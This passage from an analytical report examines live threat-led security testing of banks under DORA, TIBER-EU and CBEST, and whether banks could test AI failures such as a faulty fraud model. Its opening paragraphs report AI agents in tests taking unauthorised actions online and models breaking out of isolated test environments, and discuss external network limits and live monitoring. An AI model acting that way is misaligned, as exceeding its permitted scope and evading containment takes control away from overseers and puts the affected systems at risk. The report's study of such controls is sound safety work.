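The testers at Osterby, by contrast, know that every machine is real, and this restrains them at each step. An AI agent that believes nothing is real has much less reason to be careful. Telling an agent plainly that it is working on live systems might help, but probably isn't enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, internet access, and it still took a series of unauthorised actions online. That model, too, was running without the usual safeguards.

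The limits therefore need to sit outside the agent, for example in a network that blocks every address not on the agreed list. Someone also has to check that the block works, because the connection in Anthropic's tests was a mistake. Even a reliable barrier needs monitoring, as OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

Breaches are also hard to spot afterwards. Anthropic found the first three cases by reviewing records of past tests. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company's automated search of 141,000 records missed a fourth, and that a wider search of 481 million found no more. In a bank, a later search would come too late for anyone whose payment had gone to the wrong place. The control team would need to see an agent's actions as they happened and be able to cut it off.

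The Commission's requirements for experience and references apply to people and companies, so a red team could meet all of them and still hand part of the attack to an AI agent without anyone having tested whether the agent stays within scope.

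## Who knows about the test, and why is it kept secret?

Osterby has thousands of employees, and perhaps a dozen of them know about the test. The European Commission justifies this secrecy on the grounds that security staff who know about a test will probably be more alert than usual, which changes the result. For example, an Osterby analyst who expects testers will phone the contractor about his 2.14 a.m. login instead of closing the alert.

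If a bank warned its security staff about the test, it would look better defended than it is. It has a motive to warn them, because its supervisors assess the results.

Only the date and methods of a test can be kept secret, because DORA is a public law and anyone in Osterby's security department can work out that a test happens about every three years. Some may start to wonder whether every strange login is part of one. The ECB warns that defenders who suspect a test may depart from their normal procedures, and it lists this among the circumstances in which a bank may continue the test in the open.

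### Keeping the circle small

The Commission limits information about a test to the control team, the bank's board, the testers, the threat intelligence provider and the authority. Even the first letter goes to a single named contact, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), which applies to banks such as Osterby.

The control team must be as small as possible but still understand every system in the test and have the authority to make urgent decisions. The ECB advises choosing experts with the broadest knowledge, so the team needs fewer of them. In CBEST, the Bank of England usually expects one expert per system, and the firm needs the regulator's approval to add or remove anyone. A lawyer who helps with the contracts is told only the outline of the process and the need for secrecy.

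Team members also have to carry on with their normal jobs, and the ECB admits that doing so without raising suspicion can be hard. It wants them to sign a non-disclosure agreement at the start, partly for their own protection. It doesn't say how the agreement protects them, but presumably they can use it afterwards to show colleagues that they had to give evasive answers.

Everyone calls the test by a code name, which mustn't hint at what it stands for. "Heron" would do, but "Osterby Payments" wouldn't. The code name helps keep the test secret after ordinary slips, such as an invoice left on the wrong desk. It also protects the bank if a document goes missing. A stranger who finds a page of the testers' plan learns that some bank has a neglected file server, but not which bank.

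The Bank of England leaves CBEST's assessment of the firm's own threat intelligence staff until after the attack, so that the questions don't reveal the test.

The control group in a CBEST test must tell the regulator immediately if it knows or suspects that the secret has leaked. The ECB has the same rule for its banks, which can lose the attestation because of a leak. The Commission's rules also require the control team to consult the test manager before it involves any member of the blue team.

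These rules rely heavily on the firm to report itself. The Bank of England also makes the testers and the intelligence provider responsible for reporting a firm they suspect of tipping off its security staff. This is awkward because the firm is their client, although they also depend on the Bank for accreditation. Even then, nobody can be certain that the test stayed secret. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Template* (2020) had signatories confirm only that, "to the best of our knowledge", the blue team had no advance warning.

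### When a defender spots the testers

Suppose an Osterby analyst notices a login to the payment gateway at three in the morning on 18 January. The login used the account of an engineer who maintains the gateway, but it came from a laptop in the payments department. She phones the engineer, who says he was asleep. She locks his account, cuts the laptop off from the network and opens an incident. She has correctly identified an intrusion, but she doesn't know that the intruders are testers.

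By nine o'clock her manager wants to shut down the gateway, call the police, report the incident to the ECB and post the intruders' web addresses on a platform where banks warn one another about attacks. Against a real thief, these steps might be sensible, and some might be compulsory. During a test, closing the gateway would delay real payments, the police would investigate a crime that hadn't happened, and other banks would search their networks for Osterby's testers. If the news reached the markets, the bank's share price could fall and customers might move their money. The ECB also worries that false alarms strain the authorities unnecessarily and could damage future tests.

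To prevent this, both the ECB and the Bank of England want control-team members at the top of the chain through which staff report incidents. At Osterby, the manager needs approval for any of these steps from the chief information security officer, the executive in charge of security, who is on the control team. She asks the control team lead to compare the analyst's evidence with the testers' log, and they match. If they didn't, the bank would have a real intruder and she would let the manager go ahead.

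She then allows most of the response to continue. The ECB considers escalation a key part of the test because the bank wants to know how its staff react, and it tells the control team to intervene only if their reaction would harm the business or involve outsiders. The laptop therefore stays cut off and the investigation continues, but the gateway stays open. The control team lead pauses the testers and tells the staff as little as possible. The ECB doesn't explain how to stop staff from calling the police without giving them a reason. The security officer might deceive her own staff by saying she will call the police herself and then not doing so.

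An alarm can also bypass her. The analyst might mention the intruders to a friend at another bank, or a supplier's security staff might notice them and follow the supplier's own procedures. The ECB therefore asks the control team to manage every route an alarm could take, and the Commission requires firms to make sure the team hears when a supplier's staff detect the test.

The control team must then propose a way to continue in secret, which the test manager must approve. The team could tell the defenders that they have found a small local penetration test, which would explain the laptop without revealing the rest. It could also pause the attack until the staff relax, although Osterby can't wait long because only three weeks of its attack phase remain. The ECB warns that teams often make the mistake of pausing and then returning to methods the defenders have already caught. A third option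 is to reveal the scenario that the analyst uncovered and keep the others covert.

If the defenders keep catching the testers near the end of the test, there may be no time to try a different route. The test can then switch to catch-and-release, in which the defenders learn about the test and get a direct channel to the testers. When the defenders spot something suspicious on an agreed set of machines, they report it to the testers and unblock it if the testers confirm it is theirs. The bank still learns whether its staff can find an intruder, but it no longer learns whether they would treat one as real.

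Once the police or another bank is involved, the ECB wants the control team to halt the test immediately and reveal at least part of it. If a real attack happens during the test, the team may also have to tell the defenders about the test, because they otherwise couldn't distinguish the testers from the attackers.

### Keeping the findings confidential

The findings stay confidential even after the attack ends, but for a different reason. They would show a thief how to get in and which steps the bank missed. The testers' report lists the routes that worked. For the defenders' report, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) suggests searching the logs for steps that the bank's systems recorded but nobody noticed.

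The test manager can therefore ask for reports without sensitive information, which the Commission defines to include anything an attacker could readily use against the bank's systems. The ECB gives the names and network addresses of machines as examples. In CBEST, firms have to remove these details, along with staff names and email addresses, before the regulator sees a report, but the Bank of England's contract clauses tell them not to redact reports unnecessarily. For example, the Bank of England needs to know that testers reached the payment system through a neglected server, but not the server's name. It probably also benefits from not holding such details, because a collection of every large bank's weaknesses would attract attackers.

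Few people see even the edited versions. At a significant eurozone bank, the ECB's supervisors assess the results and the plan for fixes. Authorities in other countries can receive a summary, the plan and the attestation if they have agreed to share results. Other firms get only general lessons, in the UK through the anonymised CBEST digest. European authorities can pool anonymised findings through a centre that the ECB hosts.

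The drawback of this secrecy is that outsiders can't check an individual test. Osterby's customers can't find out how many of the four flags the testers captured, whether the bank fixed the weaknesses they found, or whether the ECB was too lenient.

Publishing a weakness can help attackers use it before the bank fixes it. Fixes can be slow, and the Bank of England expects to follow them for six to twelve months or longer. This is a good reason to keep attack paths secret, and probably to withhold a named bank's recent results, since a bad score would show criminals where to try first. But an authority could publish how many tests a year reached at least one flag, or how many interrupted a service, without helping anyone break into a bank, so the risk is a weak reason to withhold totals.

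### Does an AI failure need the same secrecy?

Suppose a bank blanks the merchant's country in the data that feeds its fraud model to see how long its staff take to notice the bad scores.

The Commission's point about alertness concerned security staff and intruders, but it seems to apply here too. If the fraud team knew that the model was going to fail this week, someone would probably take 40 blocked payments on the first morning and phone the customers. Normally about ten of the 40 would be fraudulent, so the team would raise the alarm by lunchtime after finding only one or two. In an ordinary week, perhaps nobody checks a sample. Anyone who did would easily find the fault, so the test has to measure whether anyone checks without being told to.

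The bank could still tell its staff that it will cause a fault at some point during the year, which is roughly what Osterby's staff already know about DORA tests. Secrecy matters only when the bank is testing people. If it wants to know whether the payment system switches to simpler rules when the model gives no answer, it can announce the test to everyone, because a warning won't change how the software behaves.

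Once staff detect the problem, a bank testing an AI failure also has little reason to keep the test secret. When Osterby's analyst caught the testers, the control team worked to keep the secret because part of the attack was still to come. When a fraud analyst notices bad scores, the bank has the measurement it wanted, though it might wait a little longer to see whether he switches to the simpler rules. It also has a reason to tell staff quickly, because a faulty model lets fraud through for as long as the secret lasts, while testers who sit quietly on a laptop needn't harm anyone. Someone senior would still have to intercept false alarms, such as a call that sends the model's supplier looking for a bug that isn't there.

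Whether the bank also has to keep the test secret from outsiders depends on what the model does. A fault such as a blank data field has no attacker behind it who could exploit what the bank publishes. If the faulty model only predicts how many people the call centre needs each day, the bank could announce the test date and later publish that its staff took four days to notice the fault, which might embarrass the bank but wouldn't help a thief.

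Testing a fraud model requires more secrecy, even when the fault involves no attacker, because criminals are always trying to get past the model. If they knew which day the scores would be wrong, they would use their stolen cards then. If they read that the bank takes nine days to notice a fault, they would know how long they had the next time the model failed. This complicates any plan to warn customers, since criminals would see the warning too.

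## What do the authorities do, and whom can they compel?

Osterby couldn't have turned down the ECB's letter, because any firm an authority selects must take a test under DORA. A British bank gets a similar letter, but the Bank of England words it as a request. TIBER-EU is a handbook that authorities can choose to adopt, so it doesn't oblige anyone by itself.

### Where the power comes from

CBEST is part of how the UK regulators supervise firms. The Bank of England gives three occasions for a test:

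- The regulator asks for one as part of its regular supervision.
- The firm asks for one itself, and the regulator agrees.
- The firm has had an incident, and the regulator wants to check that its repairs work.

The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, agree on which firms to list for the regular tests. Each listed firm gets a letter and then has 40 working days to contact its supervisors. The Bank's guide for firms cites no legal duty to accept a test, but few banks would want to refuse their own supervisor.

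Testing after an incident would suit AI failures well. If a bank's fraud model has already let stolen money through because a data field went blank, the supervisor could ask the bank to blank the field again and see whether anyone notices sooner.

An authority that wants to use TIBER-EU has to adopt it formally, publish a document explaining how it will apply the framework, and inform the knowledge centre that the ECB hosts. It then decides whether its tests are voluntary or compulsory. Luxembourg has both. According to the CSSF's *TIBER-LU Implementation Document*, the central bank and the financial regulator (the CSSF) run one team, which tests the firms that DORA obliges and others that volunteer. A country could also use TIBER-EU for telecoms companies or utilities, but adopting it doesn't give an authority power over companies it doesn't already supervise, so those tests would need volunteers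 or a new law.

DORA is that law for finance. The ECB applies it to significant banks such as Osterby, and national authorities apply it to most other firms. Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, for example, leaves significant banks out of its national scheme, according to its *TIBER-MT and DORA TLPT-MT National Implementation Document* (2025). The ECB can ask a national team to oversee a significant bank's test but remains ultimately responsible for it.

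The ECB published its guide for significant banks on 21 November 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The guide isn't binding, and DORA and the Commission's detailed rules take precedence over it. A significant bank can still volunteer for a TIBER-EU test through a national team, but the ECB won't count it towards the compulsory one, so Osterby can't put off the next letter by volunteering for an easier test.

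### Which firms DORA covers

Article 2 of the European Commission's detailed rules sets out which firms an authority must normally test:

| Type of firm | Who has to take a test |
|---|---|
| Banks | Those that regulators class as systemically important, globally or nationally, and banks that are part of them |
| Payment firms | Those that handled more than €150 billion of payments in each of the past two calendar years |
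| Electronic money firms | The same, or more than €40 billion of electronic money outstanding |
| Clearing houses | All |
| Central securities depositories | All |
| Trading venues | Those with the largest national share of trading in a type of product, or more than 5% of EU trading, in each of the past two years |
| Insurers | Those with more than €1.5 billion in premiums and €10 billion set aside for claims, if they also pass a higher threshold, such as €3 billion in premiums (life insurers face an extra test based on assets) |

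Clearing houses stand between buyers and sellers, so that a trade still goes through if one side goes bankrupt. Securities depositories keep the records of who owns which shares and bonds. The Commission sets no minimum size for either, probably because there are few of them and other firms couldn't easily take over their work.

Firms above the thresholds are presumed to need a test, but an authority can exempt one if its impact, importance for financial stability or technology risk doesn't justify testing. An authority can also select a firm that the table leaves out. The Commission mentions crypto companies as a type of firm whose importance may grow. Authorities consider how many other firms depend on the firm, how easily its customers could go elsewhere, how complex its systems are, and whether it can detect problems in real time.

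The authorities also consider how mature the firm's defences are, but the Commission doesn't say whether weak defences are a reason to test or a reason to wait. The ECB designed TIBER-EU for firms that are "sufficiently mature" in their technology, which suggests waiting. Waiting makes some sense, because a bank that hasn't fixed basic flaws would learn little from paying experts to exploit them for 12 weeks. But it could excuse some of the banks with the weakest defences from testing, so the authority would need another way to push them to improve.

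Nearly all of these criteria concern the damage that a firm's failure would do to the financial system. A lender with 200,000 customers whose AI model decides every loan would probably not meet them, even though a faulty model could harm every customer. The powers also apply only to financial firms, and reach their technology suppliers mainly through the firms' contracts.

### What the authority decides

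The EU authority follows a test closely and approves the documents that shape it. The UK regulator chooses the services to test and comments on most of the later steps, but leaves more of the formal decisions to the firm.

| Decision | DORA | CBEST |
|---|---|---|
| Services to test | Firm proposes, authority approves | Regulator proposes, firm signs off the final scope |
| Testing companies | Firm chooses, authority can block the contract | Firm chooses from companies that the Bank has accredited |
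| Intelligence report | Authority approves | Firm accepts, after including the regulator's comments |
| Attack plan | Firm and authority both approve | Firm accepts, regulator is informed |
| Plan for fixes | Firm writes, authority approves before it issues the attestation | Firm writes, firm and regulator agree on changes |

Under DORA, the authority approves a document if it is complete and will lead to an effective test. The Commission wants authorities to limit their approvals to documents and decisions that directly affect the test, so that the work doesn't overwhelm them.

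The ECB can veto a bank's choice of testing companies before the bank signs a contract. Osterby has to send the ECB evidence that its chosen companies meet the requirements, and it can't hire them if the ECB thinks they don't. National security rules can also be grounds for a veto. The ECB can't choose a company for the bank, so Osterby would have to find another one itself.

Osterby cannot use its own staff as testers because DORA bars significant banks from doing so, although its first documents have a space for saying whether the testers will be employees. Other firms can use internal testers with the authority's approval, as long as they bring in outside testers for every third test. The ECB gives several reasons for preferring outside testers, including that employees already know which of the bank's alarms work.

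The bank bears the risk even after all these approvals. The board is accountable for running the test safely, and the ECB states that its own test manager isn't accountable for how the test runs, what it finds or how the bank plans its repairs. If the testers crash the payment gateway while following a plan that the ECB approved, Osterby is still accountable for the crash.

Holding the bank entirely responsible is easier to defend for an accident than for an injected fault. The bank knows its own systems and picks the testers, so it is in the best position to prevent a crash. But if an authority ordered a bank to make its fraud model fail, customers could lose money as a result even if the bank had taken every precaution. The authority would then find it hard to argue that the bank was entirely responsible.

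The ECB's guide for significant banks is also less clear than it should be about stopping a test. It allows the control team to order a pause "in agreement with" the test manager, whereas the Commission's rules allow the lead to suspend the test alone. The Commission's rules take precedence, so if payments started to slow down at three in the morning, Osterby's lead could presumably stop the testers first and phone the ECB afterwards. The ECB should clarify this, because a lead who has read only the guide might wait for the ECB to answer before stopping the test.

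### Should the supervisors be involved?

The UK and EU schemes differ most in the role they give to a firm's day-to-day supervisors. In CBEST, the UK scheme, these supervisors belong to the regulator's test team, alongside cyber specialists. The Bank of England uses the results to form a view of the firm's security, and a test qualifies as CBEST only if supervisors can oversee its results and the repair plans throughout.

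The European Commission, by contrast, strongly encourages authorities to consider keeping test managers from supervising the same firm during the test, unless the authorities lack the staff or expertise to do so. Its reasons are to encourage learning and protect the secrecy of the test. This advice is in the introduction to the rules and isn't binding. Under TIBER-EU, each authority decides what role its supervisors have. Some involve them throughout, and others formally exclude them.

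The argument for separating test management from supervision is that it encourages banks to be candid. Suppose Osterby's control team lead is drawing up the scope in July and suspects that the mortgage system is the bank's weakest. She could easily justify testing only instant payments. If the test manager also writes the bank's yearly assessment, she has a good reason to leave mortgages out. If the manager's only job is to run a useful test, she has more reason to mention her suspicion, because the test is the easiest way to find out whether she is right.

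Secrecy also matters, though less. A supervisor who knows that testers are inside the payment network might ask a pointed question about it at a routine meeting, and the security staff might guess that a test is under way.

On the other side, supervisors have to make sure that the bank fixes what the testers found, and they will do this better if they understand the test. A written summary might record that the testers reached the payment gateway, but someone who followed the test would also know that an alert went off and nobody read it. The Commission accepts this point, and asks test managers and supervisors to work closely together on the summary and the plan for fixes. Accountability is another reason to involve supervisors. Customers rely on them to know how safe the bank is, so it would be odd to keep them away from the best evidence.

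In its guide, the ECB describes a test as both a learning experience and "an effective supervisory tool". The test team is in the department that runs inspections, and a separate team supervises each bank. But the ECB consults the bank's supervisors when it decides whether to select the bank and again before it approves the scope of the test. The supervisors then use the results in their work.

So the separation protects less than it seems to. Osterby's lead knows in July that the supervisors will find out the following summer which flags the testers captured. If fear of the supervisors would make her choose an easy scope, a short delay won't prevent that. The separation probably helps more in everyday conversations during the test, for example when the bank has to admit that the testers need a leg-up.

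Candour also matters less in the UK, because the regulator picks the services to test. Each arrangement therefore makes sense given who chooses the target. The worst combination would be a firm choosing its own scope and its supervisor grading the result, and the ECB's arrangement comes fairly close to that. Consulting the supervisors on the scope partly remedies this, since they may already know that the mortgage system is weak.

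Deliberately causing an AI failure would strengthen the case for involving supervisors. If a test made a bank's fraud model let stolen money through, the officials meant to protect its customers would need to know at the time, rather than from a summary months later.

### A test without a pass mark

Neither scheme has a pass mark. The ECB calls its tests snapshots rather than full assessments, and asks supervisors to treat them that way when they follow up.

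A pass mark would discourage banks from giving testers leg-ups. Suppose a bank passed if the testers captured no more than two of its four flags. If they had captured two with a month left, the control team would have a strong reason to refuse a leg-up, because helping the testers could make the bank fail. The bank would then not learn what an intruder could do from the next stage. A pass mark would also reward banks for choosing easy flags.

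The drawback is that nobody specifies in advance how bad a result must be before the authority acts. This makes the plan for fixes more important, because it turns the results into obligations. For each finding, the Commission requires the bank to describe the weakness, its root cause, the proposed fix and its priority, the expected completion date and the staff responsible. The bank must also state the risks of not fixing the weakness and, where relevant, the risks of fixing it.

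The root cause is the most useful part. At Osterby, someone closed the alert about the contractor's 2.14 a.m. login. If the rule produces 30 harmless alerts a night, the bank has to change the rule, because telling that person to be more careful is easy but won't stop the next person from closing the alerts too. The new rule might also lock out a contractor who is trying to repair the gateway at night.

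In CBEST, the Bank of England adds a useful step by asking firms to consider whether the same weaknesses exist in areas the test didn't cover. If Osterby were British, it would have to ask whether its mortgage staff ignore alerts as well. Firms also have to confirm officially when they have completed each repair.

### What an attestation is worth

According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025), the authority issues an attestation that the firm ran the test properly after the test manager has confirmed that the test followed the rules. The attestation gives the dates of the test, the functions in scope, any that the testers didn't get to, the length of the attack and the documents that the authority examined. It doesn't have to include the flags that the testers captured or the weaknesses they found.

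A bank may also receive its attestation long before it finishes its repairs, so the attestation does not certify good security. Osterby could hold a valid attestation while the weakness that let the testers in is still there.

A bank can fail to get an attestation. If the test manager sees that Osterby is deviating from the rules, the manager has to warn the control team lead so that Osterby can correct the problem. If it doesn't, the ECB can end the test and require a new one, or refuse the attestation. Under TIBER-EU, the grounds for invalidating a test include foul play by anyone involved, testers who repeatedly fall short of their role, and a loss of secrecy, quality or safety. A bank can continue an invalidated test for its own benefit, but the authority won't recognise it. A bank under DORA may therefore pay for a test lasting more than a year and still have to do another.

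Recognition matters most to firms that work in several countries, since each authority might otherwise ask for its own test. If Osterby ran a payments branch in Sweden, which is outside the eurozone, the ECB would tell the Swedish authority about the test. Under the Commission's rules, that authority would then have 20 working days to ask to observe or to assign its own test manager. The ECB would normally lead the test and make the decisions, and it could limit how many authorities take part. Observers receive the scope, the summary, the plan for fixes and the attestation. Authorities that did not take part can also recognise the test. The ECB's knowledge centre checks each national version of TIBER-EU so that authorities have grounds to trust one another's tests.

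The UK is outside this arrangement. A firm that wants one test to count in both the UK and the EU has to tell the UK regulators and then approach the other authorities itself, and the Bank of England goes ahead with a joint test only if those authorities agree. The test must also meet CBEST's minimum criteria, which include using testing companies that the Bank has accredited, so testers who satisfy the ECB might not qualify in the UK.

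## What have the tests found, and do they make firms safer?

Outsiders learn about the results mainly from the Bank of England's anonymised yearly digests of CBEST tests, which describe how testers get into banks but give very few numbers.

The Bank of England's current digest, dated January 2026, covers 2025 and draws on 13 tests of banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructures. Most of the weaknesses the testers exploited were basic. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders. Helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling, and some machines lacked security updates. Poorly tuned monitoring missed the early stages of attacks.

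The digests for 2023 and 2024 don't state how many tests they cover. The weaknesses were much the same:

| Weakness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Left in internal stores that were easy to reach | Weak, or stored as plain text | Weak, or kept in spreadsheets and open folders |
| Access rights | Accounts with more rights than they needed | Too few limits on administrators | Too few limits on administrators |
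| Networks | Poorly separated | Development systems not separated from live ones | Development systems not separated from live ones |
| Public information | Technical details in job adverts and on social media | Sensitive details in job adverts and on social media | Sensitive details in job adverts and on social media |
| Detection | Too little logging | Poorly tuned tools | Poorly tuned tools |

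None of the three digests gives the share of attacks that succeeded or of controls that failed. In the 2023 digest, the Bank of England reported that some firms' passwords resisted cracking and that some security teams removed the testers before they could affect an important service. It also reported that firms with mature security were more likely to disrupt the most sophisticated or persistent attackers, but it doesn't say how it judged maturity. If it relied partly on the test results, the finding is circular.

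In 2024 the Bank of England highlighted that some firms had detected the testers but then failed to contain them.

### Where the figure of 469 comes from

The 2025 digest reports 469 successful tactics across 13 tests, or about 36 per test. It was the first digest in which the Bank of England sorted the testers' methods using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave. There is no earlier figure to compare this count with, so it can't show whether defences are improving.

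That catalogue lists fewer than twenty tactics, each of them a goal such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. The Bank must therefore have counted the same tactics many times, but it doesn't explain how. If testers stole passwords from three machines, that could count as one success or three.

The Bank also does not report how many attempts the testers made. The defences stopped about 6% of attempts if there were 500, but about 91% if there were 5,000. Even a success rate would need careful reading, because testers choose methods they expect to work, and one route to the payment system is enough.

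### What European authorities have published

The ECB's *More than 100 TIBER tests conducted* (2023) reported that total in April 2023. The ECB again reported "more than 100" in September 2024, so readers can't tell how many tests firms completed in the seventeen months between.

Some national authorities have said more about what testers found. In *TIBER-DE* (2022), Sinn, a member of the German central bank's test team, presented lessons from German tests. In several tests, testers got in by trying the passwords "Corona21" and "Sommer21" on many accounts. Employees propped doors open while they smoked and left windows tilted overnight. In some cases, staff identified an intruder in the building and then let him go. Sinn concluded more generally that detecting an attack doesn't mean stopping it, which matches the Bank of England's finding about containment.

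The compulsory DORA tests are too new to have produced much evidence. Tuominen (2026), in *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks*, reported that the first three-year cycle had begun and that the ECB had notified more than 80 banking groups. The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, oversees tests at other kinds of firm, and the first of these firms started in 2025, according to its *DORA-update 7* (2026). A test can take more than a year, so few firms can have finished, and fewer will have completed their repairs.

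### Why do the same weaknesses come back?

One explanation is that the tests aren't fixing the problems. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* takes roughly this view, noting that the UK's most critical institutions still struggle with the basics despite rigorous simulations on live systems. In Rowe's *Bank of England on cyber defences*, the consultant Carl Hunt finds it most striking that many of the problems have lasted for years.

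The 2025 digest gives this view some support. The Bank of England warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place. Suppose Osterby's testers find a spreadsheet of passwords in the payments department, and the bank deletes it and closes the finding. The staff had kept it because six of them share an account and the official password tool allows only one user, so a month later they make another spreadsheet.

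The other explanation is that each digest covers different firms, so the same weaknesses could recur even if the tests worked perfectly. The Bank of England says its 2024 findings refer only to the firms tested in that cycle. Suppose 100 firms all keep passwords in open folders, a different 13 are tested each year, and every test gets the firm to fix the problem. In the third year the Bank would still find the problem at all 13 firms it tested, even though 26 others had already fixed it.

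However, this explanation reflects badly on the digests. The Bank publishes them so that firms can learn from each other's tests, and a firm tested in 2025 could have read the earlier digests and searched its own folders with little effort. The repetition is therefore weak evidence that tests don't help the firms that take them, and somewhat stronger evidence that the lessons don't spread to other firms.

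The digests would also not show some real improvements. A bank with 20,000 employees will probably always have someone with a bad password. If it cut the number of exposed passwords from 500 to five, testers might still find one of them, and the digest would describe the same weakness.

The firms' own scores for their threat intelligence work are just as hard to interpret. In 2023 and 2024, the day-to-day collection and analysis of intelligence was among their lowest-scoring areas. In 2025 most firms rated it their strongest, and on average they beat their targets in every area. Firms may have improved, the 2025 group may have been better to begin with, or firms may have scored themselves generously. Generous scoring is hard to dismiss, because the Bank started CBEST partly because it couldn't tell how accurate firms' own answers were.

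The Bank could partly answer whether CBEST tests make firms safer. It urges firms to change testing companies between tests, so some firms must have taken more than one. It could publish, without naming firms, how many weaknesses testers found in both a firm's first test and its second.

### What the evidence can show

A test can give strong evidence about one bank. If testers reached Osterby's payment instructions through a contractor's account, that route existed, and the bank doesn't need a control group to know it should close the route. Failing to find a route is much weaker evidence that none exists, since the testers had only 14 weeks.

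The evidence that testing makes firms safer in general is much weaker. Ideally, authorities would compare tested firms with similar untested ones, but they choose firms because they are important, and often because they are already fairly secure. De Nederlandsche Bank and Deutsche Bundesbank's *When Will My Entity Learn the Most from a TIBER Test?* advises that a firm needs a base level of security to benefit. Whatever effect the tests had, tested firms might later suffer fewer break-ins because they started out more secure, or more break-ins because large banks attract more attackers.

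Most of the favourable evidence comes from people who run the tests. Denmark's central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank (2021), based a decision about its programme on "good experiences with the tests". At a seminar in March 2026, summarised in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), an official said that Danish tests had improved resilience at technical, organisational and strategic levels, and that live tests give insights that traditional ones can't. The summary contains no supporting figures. The official may well be right, since people who have watched many tests know things that outsiders don't, but they also have reasons to think well of their own programme.

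Broader supervisory data also doesn't settle whether the tests make firms safer. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. These figures don't separate banks that had taken a threat-led test from those that hadn't.

The ECB could use the current DORA cycle to get better evidence. It has more than 80 banking groups to test and can hardly test them all at once. If it drew lots for the order, chance would decide which 40 or so groups had been tested halfway through the cycle, and the ECB could compare their yearly cyber risk scores with those of the groups still waiting. The comparison would be rough, because 80 groups is a small sample and banks waiting for a test may tighten their security in advance. It would still be more informative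 than anything the authorities have published so far.

### What a test costs

Sinn estimated in 2022 that outside providers need about 25 person-days for threat intelligence, 100 for the attack and 20 for the closing phase and overheads. At an assumed rate of €1,500 a day, those 145 days would cost about €220,000.

Danmarks Nationalbank's *Tender for a Framework Agreement on the delivery of TIBER-DK related services* (2023) reports that the central bank agreed to spend 6 million kroner, or about €800,000, on tests of itself over four years. The document doesn't say how many tests that covers, but two would cost about €400,000 each. The bank received three bids, none of which fully met its requirements, so it had to negotiate with the bidders. That suggests qualified testers were scarce even before DORA, and the new cycle will probably increase demand for them.

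The test also takes up the firm's own staff time. The ECB's estimates of weekly hours imply that a control team with a lead and four other members would spend roughly 75 to 165 working days in total on a 14-week attack. That is about as much work as the outside providers do, and the estimate excludes the months of preparation and the repairs.

These sums are small for a bank whose failure could disrupt a country's payments, but they could be hard for a small insurer to justify. The Dutch central bank, DNB, offers a modular alternative called Advanced Red Teaming, which lets firms adapt the scope and frequency of tests to their needs and the maturity of their security.

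### One moment in three years

Hunt's main criticism in Rowe is that CBEST tests are "limited point in time assessments". A 14-week attack every three years covers about 9% of the period. Osterby might fix its alert for contractors' accounts in May and have the testers confirm that it works. If a supplier then changed the format of the login records in October and the alert stopped working, nobody would find out until the next test or until a thief logged in.

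Hunt argues that the tests should supplement a firm's own work, which should combine automated testing of controls with close tracking of threats and repairs. This seems right, because automated tests and red teams find different things. A program could repeat the contractor's login every week and report when the alert fails, which no bank would pay a red team to do. But it probably wouldn't discover that an attacker could phone the helpdesk, use the contractor's identity and then search a neglected file server. People who spend three months trying to reach a flag can find new routes, and the bank can then automate checks on those routes.

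In its 2025 digest, the Bank of England likewise tells firms to confirm that they made each repair and to check that it works in practice and reduces their exposure.

### Would a live AI failure teach enough to justify the risk?

The strongest argument from these findings for a live AI exercise is that it would test how people respond. German employees recognised an intruder and let him leave, and British firms detected testers without containing them. A bank could fail in the same way with its fraud model if an analyst noticed bad scores but nobody on duty was allowed to switch to the simpler rules. Running bad data through a copy of the model wouldn't reveal that problem.

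Many of the published weaknesses could have been found without a live attack. A bank can search its folders for passwords without hiring testers to imitate criminals. It can also ask whether anyone regularly checks a sample of blocked payments. If nobody does, the bank would be slow to notice bad scores from the model that screens payments, and it should fix that before running a test that puts real payments at risk.

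CREST recommends a similar order, even though it accredits the companies that sell these tests. Under its suggested roadmap, firms would fix urgent basic problems in the first two years and run threat-led tests only in years five to ten, according to *CREST Urges Whole-Ecosystem Approach to Financial Cyber Resilience* (Mascellino, 2026).

Attacks seem to cause only a small share of real incidents. The EU's supervisory authorities counted 3,383 major technology incidents across the EU financial sector in 2025 (FOW, 2026). According to nocash.ro, only 10% were related to cybersecurity, and the main causes were system failures and external events. Tuominen says that 38% of the major incidents that banks reported in 2025 began with an IT change. Threat-led tests don't rehearse incidents of that kind, which would have included the blank data field in the fraud model.

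This partly supports the case for testing faults. The figures count incidents but don't measure the harm, and one successful attack could do more damage than a hundred short outages. They also don't show how many incidents involved AI. Firms can report only the failures they notice, so the figures might leave out a model's wrong answers that nobody notices. The AFM already thinks it receives too few incident reports.

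Anyone proposing a live AI exercise would also need better evidence of its benefits than the authorities have published for threat-led tests, because even a well-run exercise could cost customers money.

An AI exercise would be easier to measure. The bank could record how long staff took to notice the failure, how many payments received a bad score, and whether the switch to simpler rules worked, then repeat the exercise a year later. If staff took nine days to notice the first time and two days the second, that would be better evidence of improvement than anything in the three CBEST digests. The bank would need to corrupt a different field the second time, because staff would probably be watching the merchant's country.

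## Can a test reach an AI supplier that many firms share?

Suppose Osterby rents its fraud model from Kestrel, an invented company that runs the same model for eleven other banks and several online shops. On a Thursday evening Kestrel releases an update that misreads the merchant's country, and by Friday all twelve banks are blocking the wrong payments. The bank in the earlier example missed 600 extra frauds a day, so twelve banks of that size would miss 7,200.

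A shared fault can also be harder to notice. An analyst worried about rising fraud losses might ask whether other banks have the same problem, and conclude from their similar figures that criminals are more active that week. Once the banks find the cause, all twelve call Kestrel on the same morning.

### How much do firms rely on outside models?

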